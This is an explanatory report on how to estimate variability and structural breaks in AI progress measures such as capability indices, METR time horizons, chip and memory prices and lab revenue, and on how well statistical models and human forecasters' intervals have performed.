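# Forecasting the variability of AI progress measures and the breaks in their trends

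## The measures, their variability and what counts as a break

Measures of AI progress track what AI systems can do, what their computing costs and how much revenue they bring in. Most of these measures move fast, and some have changed pace abruptly. A forecast therefore needs a range as well as a central value, to show how far the measure may stray from its expected path. Forecasters can calculate that range from past data, ask people for probabilities, or derive it from the prices of contracts traded on the outcome. Which of these sources gives ranges of the right width, and can any of them help forecasters anticipate a break in the trend?

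### What each measure counts

The usual test of an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems scored from 0% to 100%. Changes are measured in percentage points, and a new score appears whenever someone runs a new model on the problems. Scores distinguish models only in the middle of the range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and that a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Models pass through the middle quickly, so scores on a single benchmark follow an S-curve and then flatten, even if models keep improving.

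The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch estimates all three together from all the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

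The effect of one ECI point on a model's expected score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model that climbs from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Each extra point multiplies the odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, by e^α, where α is the slope. That factor is about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A newly released model gets a value once it has at least four benchmark scores, and each refit can shift old values slightly.

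The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is given in minutes or hours of human work and indicates how difficult the tasks are, while the model often completes them several times faster.

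METR publishes time horizons at irregular intervals. The update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows three batches of new scores in February 2026 and then none until 10 April. Some prominent models, including GPT-5.5, had no score on that page.

The remaining measures are financial. A GPU rental price is the price of using one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which firms train and run AI models, for an hour. Price indices collect these quotes about daily, and a usable series has to track one chip and one type of contract. Laboratory revenue usually reaches the public as an annualised figure, the latest month multiplied by twelve, so a laboratory with sales of $2 billion last month has annualised revenue of $24 billion. These figures come out when a company releases them or someone leaks them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows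 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's recent stock-market listing, which should put its accounts on a regular schedule. Chip-makers' share prices are the best recorded of these measures, since exchanges publish every trade. Because a company can split its shares at will, analysts use the percentage change in price rather than the dollar price of one share.

A share has about 250 daily closing prices a year, while Epoch's scores contain only six new records from 2025.

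### Why growth calls for logarithms

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the last step is fifteen times as large as the first (540 against 36). In doublings, which a base-2 logarithm counts, the steps are 3.3, 2.2 and 2.0. The first step took 21 months and the last took six, so the pace increased, but by far less than a factor of fifteen.

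Measuring variability in minutes has the same problem. A 10% error is 24 seconds on GPT-4's horizon and 72 minutes on Opus 4.6's, so a standard deviation in minutes would make the series look far more erratic over time when it had only grown. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, and steady exponential growth into a straight line. They are also used for prices and revenue.

The ECI does not need to be converted to a logarithm. Its points already multiply odds, so it behaves like one. Epoch AI estimated at the index's launch that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Taking the logarithm of an ECI score would do harm because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would leave the differences between models the same but shrink all the percentage changes.

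Equal steps on either scale are not necessarily equally hard. The even spacing of the ECI depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. For time horizons, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need, and found that difficulty for AIs is nearly flat between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would rise quickly through the flat range and more slowly after it, and the chart would show a change of pace caused by the scale.

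### Four kinds of spread

People use "uncertainty" for at least four different quantities, and a width that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

**Variability over time** is how far a measure's changes scatter around their expected value. For example, the frontier series of the ECI tracks the best score by any model up to each date. In Epoch AI's table, it rose by 5.8, 4.1, 5.9, 0, 6.5, 1.3 and 4.0 points in the seven quarters from April 2024 to December 2025. The mean is 3.9 points a quarter and the standard deviation is about 2.5. Seven values give only a rough estimate, and the zero means only that no model beat o1 in early 2025.

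**Measurement error** is the gap between the published number and the one a perfect measurement would give. The same table puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than an average quarter's progress, so some of the quarterly scatter must be measurement noise. GPT-5 lacks an interval only because Epoch fixed its score at 150 by convention.

The error is larger for time horizons, and the stated intervals do not capture all of it. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and explained that results grow more sensitive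 to modelling choices as models solve more of the suite.

**A forecaster's uncertainty** is the spread of the probabilities that one person assigns to future values. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

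Those two ranges carry different probabilities, so comparing them requires a common unit. If both follow a bell curve on a log scale, Cotra's forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings and METR's measurement about 0.93. This conversion is crude because METR's interval is lopsided around 12 hours. Still, a forecast of the figure METR will publish has to allow for both measurement error and nearly a year of unknown progress, and Cotra's range is slightly too narrow even for a measurement error of that size alone. The measurement error may have shrunk since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and according to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

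**Disagreement among forecasters** is the spread between different people's central values. It can be small even when every forecaster is very unsure. Suppose five forecasters expect an ECI of 168 and five expect 172, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their central values have a standard deviation of 2 points. Pooling the ten forecasts with equal weight gives a variance of 5² + 2² = 29, or a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. A reader who mistook the disagreement for the total uncertainty would draw a range less than half as wide as it should be.

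### Three kinds of break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. It can affect the series' level, slope or variability. The monthly series below are invented, and each has a break after month 4.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 |
| Level | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 110 | 111 | 112 | 113 |
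| Slope | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Variability | 100 | 100.5 | 102 | 102.5 | 104 | 102 | 106 | 104 | 108 |

In a level break, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate, five points above its old path. After a slope break, it grows by two points a month instead of one. After a variability break, it still gains one point a month on average, but its monthly changes differ from that average by three points instead of half a point. If the level series had dropped back to 106 in month 6, the 110 would have been an outlier, not a break, so nobody can be sure of a break on the day it happens. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a recent claim of a slope break, METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

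Slope breaks affect long forecasts most. Suppose the frontier horizon is one hour and a forecaster expects it to double every seven months, the figure in METR's original paper. The day after the forecast, the doubling time shortens to four months. After t months the forecast is off by t × (1/4 − 1/7) doublings, an error that grows in proportion to time. Ordinary scatter grows more slowly. If the monthly changes are independent with a standard deviation of, say, 0.3 doublings, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √t. The last two columns show the error divided by this standard deviation, for the slope break and, for comparison, for a level break that doubles the horizon once.

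| Months ahead | Forecast | Outcome after slope break | Outcome ÷ forecast | Slope-break error, in standard deviations | Level-break error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 35 hours | 512 hours | 14.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the forecast. With these numbers, the slope break alone does not push the outcome outside the interval until about month 21, when the forecast is already too low by a factor of almost five. The level break, by contrast, makes the three-month forecast badly wrong but later becomes hard to distinguish from the scatter.

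### How to judge an interval

The simplest check on interval forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. For 80% intervals, that should be about eight in ten. Coverage is a weak test when the record is short. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 80% intervals, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will contain the outcome. Coverage is also easy to game, since a forecaster can reach 80% by making eight intervals absurdly wide and two absurdly narrow.

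The probability integral transform uses more of the forecast. It records where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. For Cotra's forecast, the value would be 0.5 if the best horizon at the end of 2026 were 24 hours, and 0.8 if it were 40 hours. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the forecast ranges were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the ranges were too wide. If they cluster near 1 only, the forecasts were too low.

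The interval score compares forecasters by rewarding narrow ranges and penalizing misses, and lower scores are better. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a (a is unrelated to the slope α above), the score is the width plus 2/a times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 2/a times as much whenever the outcome lies above. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the upper end is exactly a/2, and the same holds for outcomes below the lower end. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper.

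Cotra's range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, so a is 0.4 and the penalty factor is 5. The range is 1.4 doublings wide. A more cautious forecaster might give 10 to 80 hours, which is 3 doublings wide. If the outcome is 30 hours, both ranges contain it, and Cotra has the better (lower) score, 1.4 against 3. If the outcome is 80 hours, it is one doubling above her upper end, so her score is 1.4 + 5 = 6.4, and the cautious forecaster's score of 3 is better.

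One such result is very weak evidence, and a long list of them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Three-year forecasts issued every month for a year cover mostly the same period, so a single slope break can make all twelve miss in the same direction. Counting them as twelve independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence against the forecaster.

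## Estimating variability from the past record

The most direct way to set the width of a forecast range is to measure how far a series has strayed from its trend and assume it will keep straying about as far. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts should be at each forecast horizon. They then checked the result against the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals, which have been recorded for far longer than any measure of AI progress.

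### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Small changes in y are close to percentage changes, so −0.10 is a fall of about 10%, while −0.45 is a fall of 36%. Farmer and Lafond assume that the log cost in year t is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock n(t) is the difference between the change in year t and that average. The shocks are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K is the variability of the series over one year.

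To forecast τ years ahead, take today's value and add τ times the drift. Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster uses the average of the last m yearly changes. In that average all the middle values cancel, which leaves (y(t) − y(t−m))/m, and only the first and last years of the window matter. What actually happens is that the cost moves by τ times the true drift plus τ new shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

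error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the τ new shocks

The new shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes and has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. The first part of the error depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, so the two variances also add:

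variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The drift term starts smaller than the other term but grows faster. With five past changes, the two are equal five years ahead, and after that most of the error comes from having the wrong slope.

| Years ahead (m = 5) | From new shocks | From the estimated drift | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 K |
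| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 K |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 K |

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. A short window may contain only quiet years, which makes the estimate too small and the errors very large relative to it. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by dividing each error by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m). The result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. For m = 5, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of 1.96.

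After this scaling, the distribution no longer depends on the technology or the horizon, so a one-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors can go into the same test. This is important because most series have only 10 to 20 points.

A more familiar way to extrapolate is to fit a line or curve to past data and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, reviews this general approach. For a straight line in logs, the model is y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), where e(t) is that year's distance from the line. The formula looks similar to the random walk's, but shocks have very different effects. If the cost is 30% above the line this year, the regression forecasts a return to the line next year. The random walk applies the usual drift from the new, higher cost, so shocks accumulate. With a known slope and a yearly standard deviation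 of 0.1 in both models, the error nine years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the regression and 0.3 under the random walk.

Tests for distinguishing these two processes have little power on series this short. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average, especially a few years ahead.

### How the formula did on 53 technologies

A model's errors on the data used to fit it are a poor guide to its future errors. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which forecast ranges based on such errors were too narrow, and they ran hindcasts instead. For every technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the five most recent changes as of that year and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

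The errors grew with the horizon at the rate the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk implies, far more than chance could explain. Ranges from the simple formula should therefore have been about 1.4 times as wide.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap between predicted and actual forecast errors to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They replace the independent shock with v(t) + θv(t−1), so that a share θ of last year's shock carries over into this year. A single value, θ = 0.63, brings the predicted errors into line with the actual ones and implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Part of this correlation may come from recording costs as calendar-year averages, which can itself create autocorrelation.

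Autocorrelation has a large effect on a long forecast. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 past changes, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and found a chance of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. With the same inputs but no autocorrelation, the chance is only about 1%.

The model deserves less credit for its fit than the close match suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to reproduce these same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which their tests rejected. They attribute this to short series and suspect that θ differs between technologies. The fit is still some evidence for the model, because a single value of θ might not have matched the errors at all 20 horizons. The scaled errors also followed the predicted t distribution.

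Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record could not have applied that filter, so it probably makes the hindcasts look too accurate. The series also vary in length. US milk has 79 years of data and alone supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, although Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally made no qualitative difference.

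Farmer and Lafond point to several clear structural breaks in their data and did not try to remove them, so the measured hindcast errors include the effects of those breaks. θ may also partly reflect slow changes in drift. Beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than forecast, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

Their data also contain a regularity that nobody had predicted. Technologies that improve faster are also more variable, and a straight-line fit gives

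K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

with an R² of 0.87. A technology whose cost falls by 0.10 a year in logs should have a K of about 0.10, and one that falls by 0.50 a K of about 0.40. The fit leans heavily on five fast technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), since none of the other 48 improves by more than 0.12 a year. But a fit on logarithmic scales, which gives those five less influence, still has an R² of 0.73. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations, and they test neither idea. For a forecaster with a new and fast-moving series, the line at least gives a first guess at K.

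### Memory prices as a test

For DRAM, the working memory of computers and AI servers, Farmer and Lafond's table lists a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38, both estimated from 37 years of data. If a forecaster had obtained those values from just five changes, the central forecast for next year would be e^(−0.45) = 0.64 times today's price. The 95% interval would extend 2.78 × 1.10 × 0.38 = 1.16 either side of that forecast in logs, so the price should end up between 0.20 and 2.0 times today's.

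In 2026 the price change exceeded even this wide range, which runs from an 80% fall to a doubling. Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) collects the yearly changes in average DRAM price from the annual reports of Micron, one of the three largest producers. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the average rose by about 180%, a factor of 2.8. Part of the increase reflects a shift in Micron's sales towards expensive memory for data centres, but prices also rose across the industry. Industry-wide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%, and TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* attributes most of the revenue growth to higher prices.

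Whether such a rise discredits the model depends on how well the forecaster is supposed to know its parameters.

| What the forecaster knows | 95% interval for next year's price | Chance of a factor of 2.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Drift and K exactly | 0.30 to 1.34 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Estimates from 36 changes | 0.29 to 1.39 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Estimates from 5 changes | 0.20 to 2.0 | 1 in 80 |

A forecaster with only five past changes could put this year's rise down to bad luck. Memory was also picked as an example because its price made the news, and among 53 technologies a one-in-80 surprise should turn up every year or two. But the middle row describes the evidence better, because the estimates rest on 36 changes, and with that many the rise is hard to put down to luck. Either DRAM price changes have much heavier tails than a bell curve, or their behaviour has changed since Farmer and Lafond's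 data ended.

Autocorrelation makes the episode less surprising. According to Libnanews, Micron's average price had already risen by just over 10% in fiscal 2024 and just over 40% in 2025. The drift implied a 36% fall in each year. Over three years, the price rose by a factor of about 4.4. With m = 5, the simple formula puts the upper end of the three-year 95% interval at 2.6. Allowing for autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 raises the upper end to about 4.5, so the interval just contains the outcome. The 4.5 is rough because the formula with autocorrelation is only approximate for such a short window.

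The rise also illustrates the difference between shocks that persist and shocks that fade. A trend regression would forecast that prices fall sharply back to their old trend. EconoTimes reports in *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects DRAM prices to keep rising through most of 2027, with growth slowing from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two. If that is even roughly right, prices will still reflect the shock a year from now.

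### When variability itself moves

Farmer and Lafond treat K as constant and give every year in the window equal weight, which makes sense with one observation a year. Equal weights work less well for daily financial data, where large moves clearly cluster together and last week's returns are therefore more informative about tomorrow's variability than last year's.

An exponentially weighted estimate lets the influence of old data fade gradually. Let r be today's return (the percentage change in price) and σ² the estimated variance. Each day the forecaster updates

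new σ² = λ × old σ² + (1 − λ) × r²

The formula treats the average return as zero, which is close enough for daily returns. A common choice of λ for them is 0.94. Today's squared return then gets a weight of 6%, yesterday's gets 5.6%, and the one from 11 days ago gets about half the weight of today's.

Suppose a share's price has moved by about 2% a day for months and then falls 8% in a day. The new variance is 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 64 = 7.6, so the estimated standard deviation rises from 2% to 2.8%. An equally weighted average over 60 days would give 2.2%. That estimate would stay near 2.2% until the 8% day dropped out of the window, then fall back to 2% overnight although nothing had happened in the market.

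The exponentially weighted estimate has no notion of a normal level. Its forecast for next month is the same 2.8% as for tomorrow. GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) adds one, through a constant ω:

new σ² = ω + γ × r² + β × old σ²

γ sets how strongly variance reacts to today's return, and β sets how slowly the reaction fades. If γ + β is below 1, variance drifts back towards a long-run value of ω/(1 − γ − β). With ω = 0.08, γ = 0.08 and β = 0.90, the long-run variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2% a day. If variance starts at that level, the same 8% fall raises it to 0.08 + 5.12 + 3.6 = 8.8, a standard deviation of 3.0%. The expected excess over 4 then shrinks by 2% a day, so half of it should be gone after about 34 trading days, when the forecast standard deviation is 2.5%. When ω is zero and γ + β is 1, GARCH reduces to the exponentially weighted formula.

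Forecasters choose ω, γ and β to make the observed returns as probable as possible, which takes at least hundreds of observations. Chip-makers' shares have that many, and daily GPU rental prices are approaching that number. A capability index with a handful of new records a year has far too few. The GARCH model also has a fixed long-run level of variability, an assumption that a lasting break in variability would violate.

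### How far back to look

Each of these estimates requires choosing how much of the past to use. If drift and variability are constant, using more is always better. Going from 4 past changes to 16 cuts the error variance of a ten-year forecast from 35K² to about 16K² and improves the estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond tried windows from 4 to 16 changes and found that errors fell with window length roughly as they should under constant parameters. Older data therefore improved forecasts of technology costs, at least for technologies with enough history to run the test.

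The results for prices of AI services are much less reassuring. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks what developers charge for access to their models, adjusted for capability. Zhu takes a window of consecutive months and regresses the log of each model's price on its capability, with a separate effect for each month. The difference between the last two month effects gives the latest price change at constant capability. Zhu then moves the window forward a month at a time and chains the changes together.

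The price of a completed task appears to rise or fall depending on the length of the window used to measure it. With 7-month windows, the price rises by 0.79 a year in logs, which more than doubles it, while with 13-month windows it falls by 0.48 a year, or 38%.

Neither conclusion is well supported. The first estimate has a 95% interval from −0.16 to +1.75 and the second from −1.45 to +0.62, so both are consistent with no change. The two estimates also cover different months. A 13-month window produces no price change until it is full, so that series runs only from March to July 2026, while the 7-month series starts in September 2025. In a short record, a longer window necessarily changes both the smoothing and the period studied. In the November revision, Zhu withdraws the per-task result from the paper's first version (August) because the data do not establish it.

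The data on the price per token (the unit of text by which developers bill) are firmer. Zhu estimates that this price fell by 0.51 a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Adding or dropping a single month still changes the estimate noticeably. Starting in February 2025 lowers the rate of decline to 0.43, and adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, although the 203 models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero. The index moved in August because Zhu had to switch from archived price pages to live ones.

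The rate is this sensitive because the decline came in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when newly listed models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano offered more capability for the money while prices of existing models barely moved. The index fell by 0.81 in the eleven months to December 2025 and then rose by 0.05 over the next seven. Someone who extended the 2025 pace would have forecast a further fall of about 40% by July 2026.

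### What is awkward about AI series

Variability is hard to estimate from few data points. The seven quarterly changes in the ECI's frontier series in 2024 and 2025 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the changes were independent draws from a normal distribution, seven of them would only narrow the true standard deviation to between 1.6 and 5.4 points. The upper figure gives forecast ranges more than three times as wide as the lower one.

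Farmer and Lafond got around the same problem by assuming that all technologies follow one kind of process, with different values of μ and K, and testing the formula on all of them together. Forecasters could pool AI benchmarks in the same way, but the benchmarks would be less independent than products such as milk and transistors, since one strong model raises the scores on many benchmarks at once.

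Irregular release dates are easy to handle if shocks build up steadily with time. The forecaster divides the total change by the total time to get the drift, then divides each surprise (the gain minus the expected drift) by the square root of the number of months since the previous release. With a drift of one point a month, a gain of six points after four months is a surprise of two points, which scales to 2/√4 = 1. A gain of three points after one month is also a two-point surprise, but it scales to 2 and so implies more variability.

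Progress measures change very little between releases. Zhu's index moves when models enter the market, and a frontier score moves only when one of them sets a record. The number of records in the period is therefore another source of variability. Suppose each record lifts an index by two points on average, with a standard deviation of one. If there are exactly six records a year, the yearly gain has a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of √6, or 2.4. If records arrive at random at an average rate of six a year, the mean is still 12, but the variance is 6 × (2² + 1²) = 30 and the standard deviation is 5.5. Laboratories consider their competitors when timing releases, so records probably follow neither pattern, and two or three years of data are too few to show what pattern they do follow.

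A frontier series also cannot fall unless old scores are revised. Yet a normal distribution with the mean (3.9) and standard deviation (2.5) of the ECI's quarterly gains gives a fall a probability of about 6%. A quarter whose releases all score below the record appears as a zero instead. And because the record is the highest measured score, it tends to belong to a model whose measurement error was favourable. The next model has to beat that inflated score, which can produce a flat stretch even if progress has not slowed.

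Measurement error distorts long forecasts in the other direction. In an ordinary series, if each published value carries an independent error with standard deviation s, the change from one value to the next has variance K² + 2s², where K is the standard deviation of the underlying shocks. The shocks accumulate over the forecast, but measurement error enters only at the start and the end. If K is 2 points a quarter and s is 1.5 points, quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and multiplying that by √12 gives an uncertainty of 10 points three years ahead. The correct figure is √(12 × 4 + 4.5), or 7.2 points, before any allowance for error in the drift.

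## Forecasters' stated uncertainty and how accurate it has been

Six new records a year are very little data for a forecasting formula. Human forecasters can also use information that past values don't contain, such as a laboratory's release plans or the size of a data centre under construction. But surveys often publish only enough detail to check forecasters' central estimates, not the width of their ranges.

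### From percentiles to a pooled distribution

Survey researchers usually ask each person for a few percentiles. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting. On most numerical questions, each forecaster gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Someone who puts the 75th percentile of a benchmark score at 60% thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a higher score.

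Three percentiles specify the middle of a distribution but not its tails, so an analyst who wants the full distribution has to assume a shape. For example, a normal distribution and a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom can both have their quartiles one point either side of the median, but the 99th percentile is then 3.4 points above the median under the normal and 5.9 under the t. A large break in the trend would put the outcome in the tails, where the stated probability depends mostly on the analyst's choice of curve.

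The usual way to pool forecasters is to average their distributions. This is the same as picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. Let forecaster i have mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and let M be the average of the means. An outcome drawn from forecaster i has an expected squared distance from M of σ_i² + (μ_i − M)². Averaging over all forecasters gives

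variance of the pool = average of the σ_i² + variance of the μ_i

Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another expects 60% with a standard deviation of 20. The average of their variances is (100 + 400)/2 = 250. Their means are each 10 points from the midpoint of 50%, so the variance between the means is 100. Pooling the two forecasts with equal weight gives a variance of 250 + 100 = 350, or a standard deviation of 18.7 points.

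If the second forecaster changed their central value to 40% but stayed just as unsure, the standard deviation of the two central values would drop from 10 points to zero, while the pool's standard deviation would still be 15.8 points. Adding a thousand more forecasters would only give a more precise measure of how much their opinions differ.

In the Institute's panel, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variance, averaged over all questions that allow a range, and the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49%. This makes the standard deviation of the experts' central values about 71% (√0.51) of the total standard deviation. The proportions vary with the forecast horizon. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For 2030, the middle half of the experts'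 medians runs from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

Pooling can also make a range too wide. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an average of well-calibrated distributions is not well calibrated. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters have independent information, and each one's central value misses the outcome with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their central values misses with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. But the pooled distribution has a variance of 100 plus, on average, another 50 for the gap between the central values. Its standard deviation is therefore about 12.2 points, 1.7 times as wide as it should be. If the individual forecasters are overconfident, the extra width may happen to correct for it.

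### The Metaculus tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The tournament had 111 questions on AI progress and offered prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved clearly, and Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed the pooled forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

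The analysis used the probability integral transform to locate each outcome within its forecast distribution. Across all 69 questions, the results did not differ significantly from the even spread that good forecasts should produce. But errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. AI systems did better on benchmarks than Metaculus expected, while computing performance and the number of new research papers grew less than expected. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference. Some of the worst errors on computing came from a spike in GPU prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

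A test on 69 outcomes is also weak, because it rejects an even spread only if some cumulative share is off by about 16 percentage points. In the same analysis, when progress fell short of the median forecast, it fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. In good forecasts, only one in five of these shortfalls would be below the 10th percentile. If roughly half the outcomes were below the median, at least a quarter of all outcomes were below the 10th percentile, instead of the expected tenth. That gap of about 15 points is just too small for the test to detect. The pooled distributions were probably too narrow on the low side.

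Accuracy in this tournament was mediocre. Metaculus scores a forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability density it gave to the outcome, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the allowed range. The tournament average was 0.70, so the forecasts typically gave the outcome 1.6 times the density of the uniform distribution. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, or 4.5 times. Part of the difference may be because the tournament's questions were harder, since many of them closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Forecasts by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts on an earlier, much smaller set of 11 resolved numerical questions scored 1.77.

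Scores did not get worse when questions took longer to resolve after closing. They also did not improve with more forecasters, though every question already had at least 25.

### Seven questions about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI analysed the answers. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and a little over a third of those who answered each question did. These intervals make the survey one of the few on AI that allow a direct check of how often the outcomes fell within forecasters' stated ranges.

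| Question | Value when the forecasts began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
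| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% of 111 |

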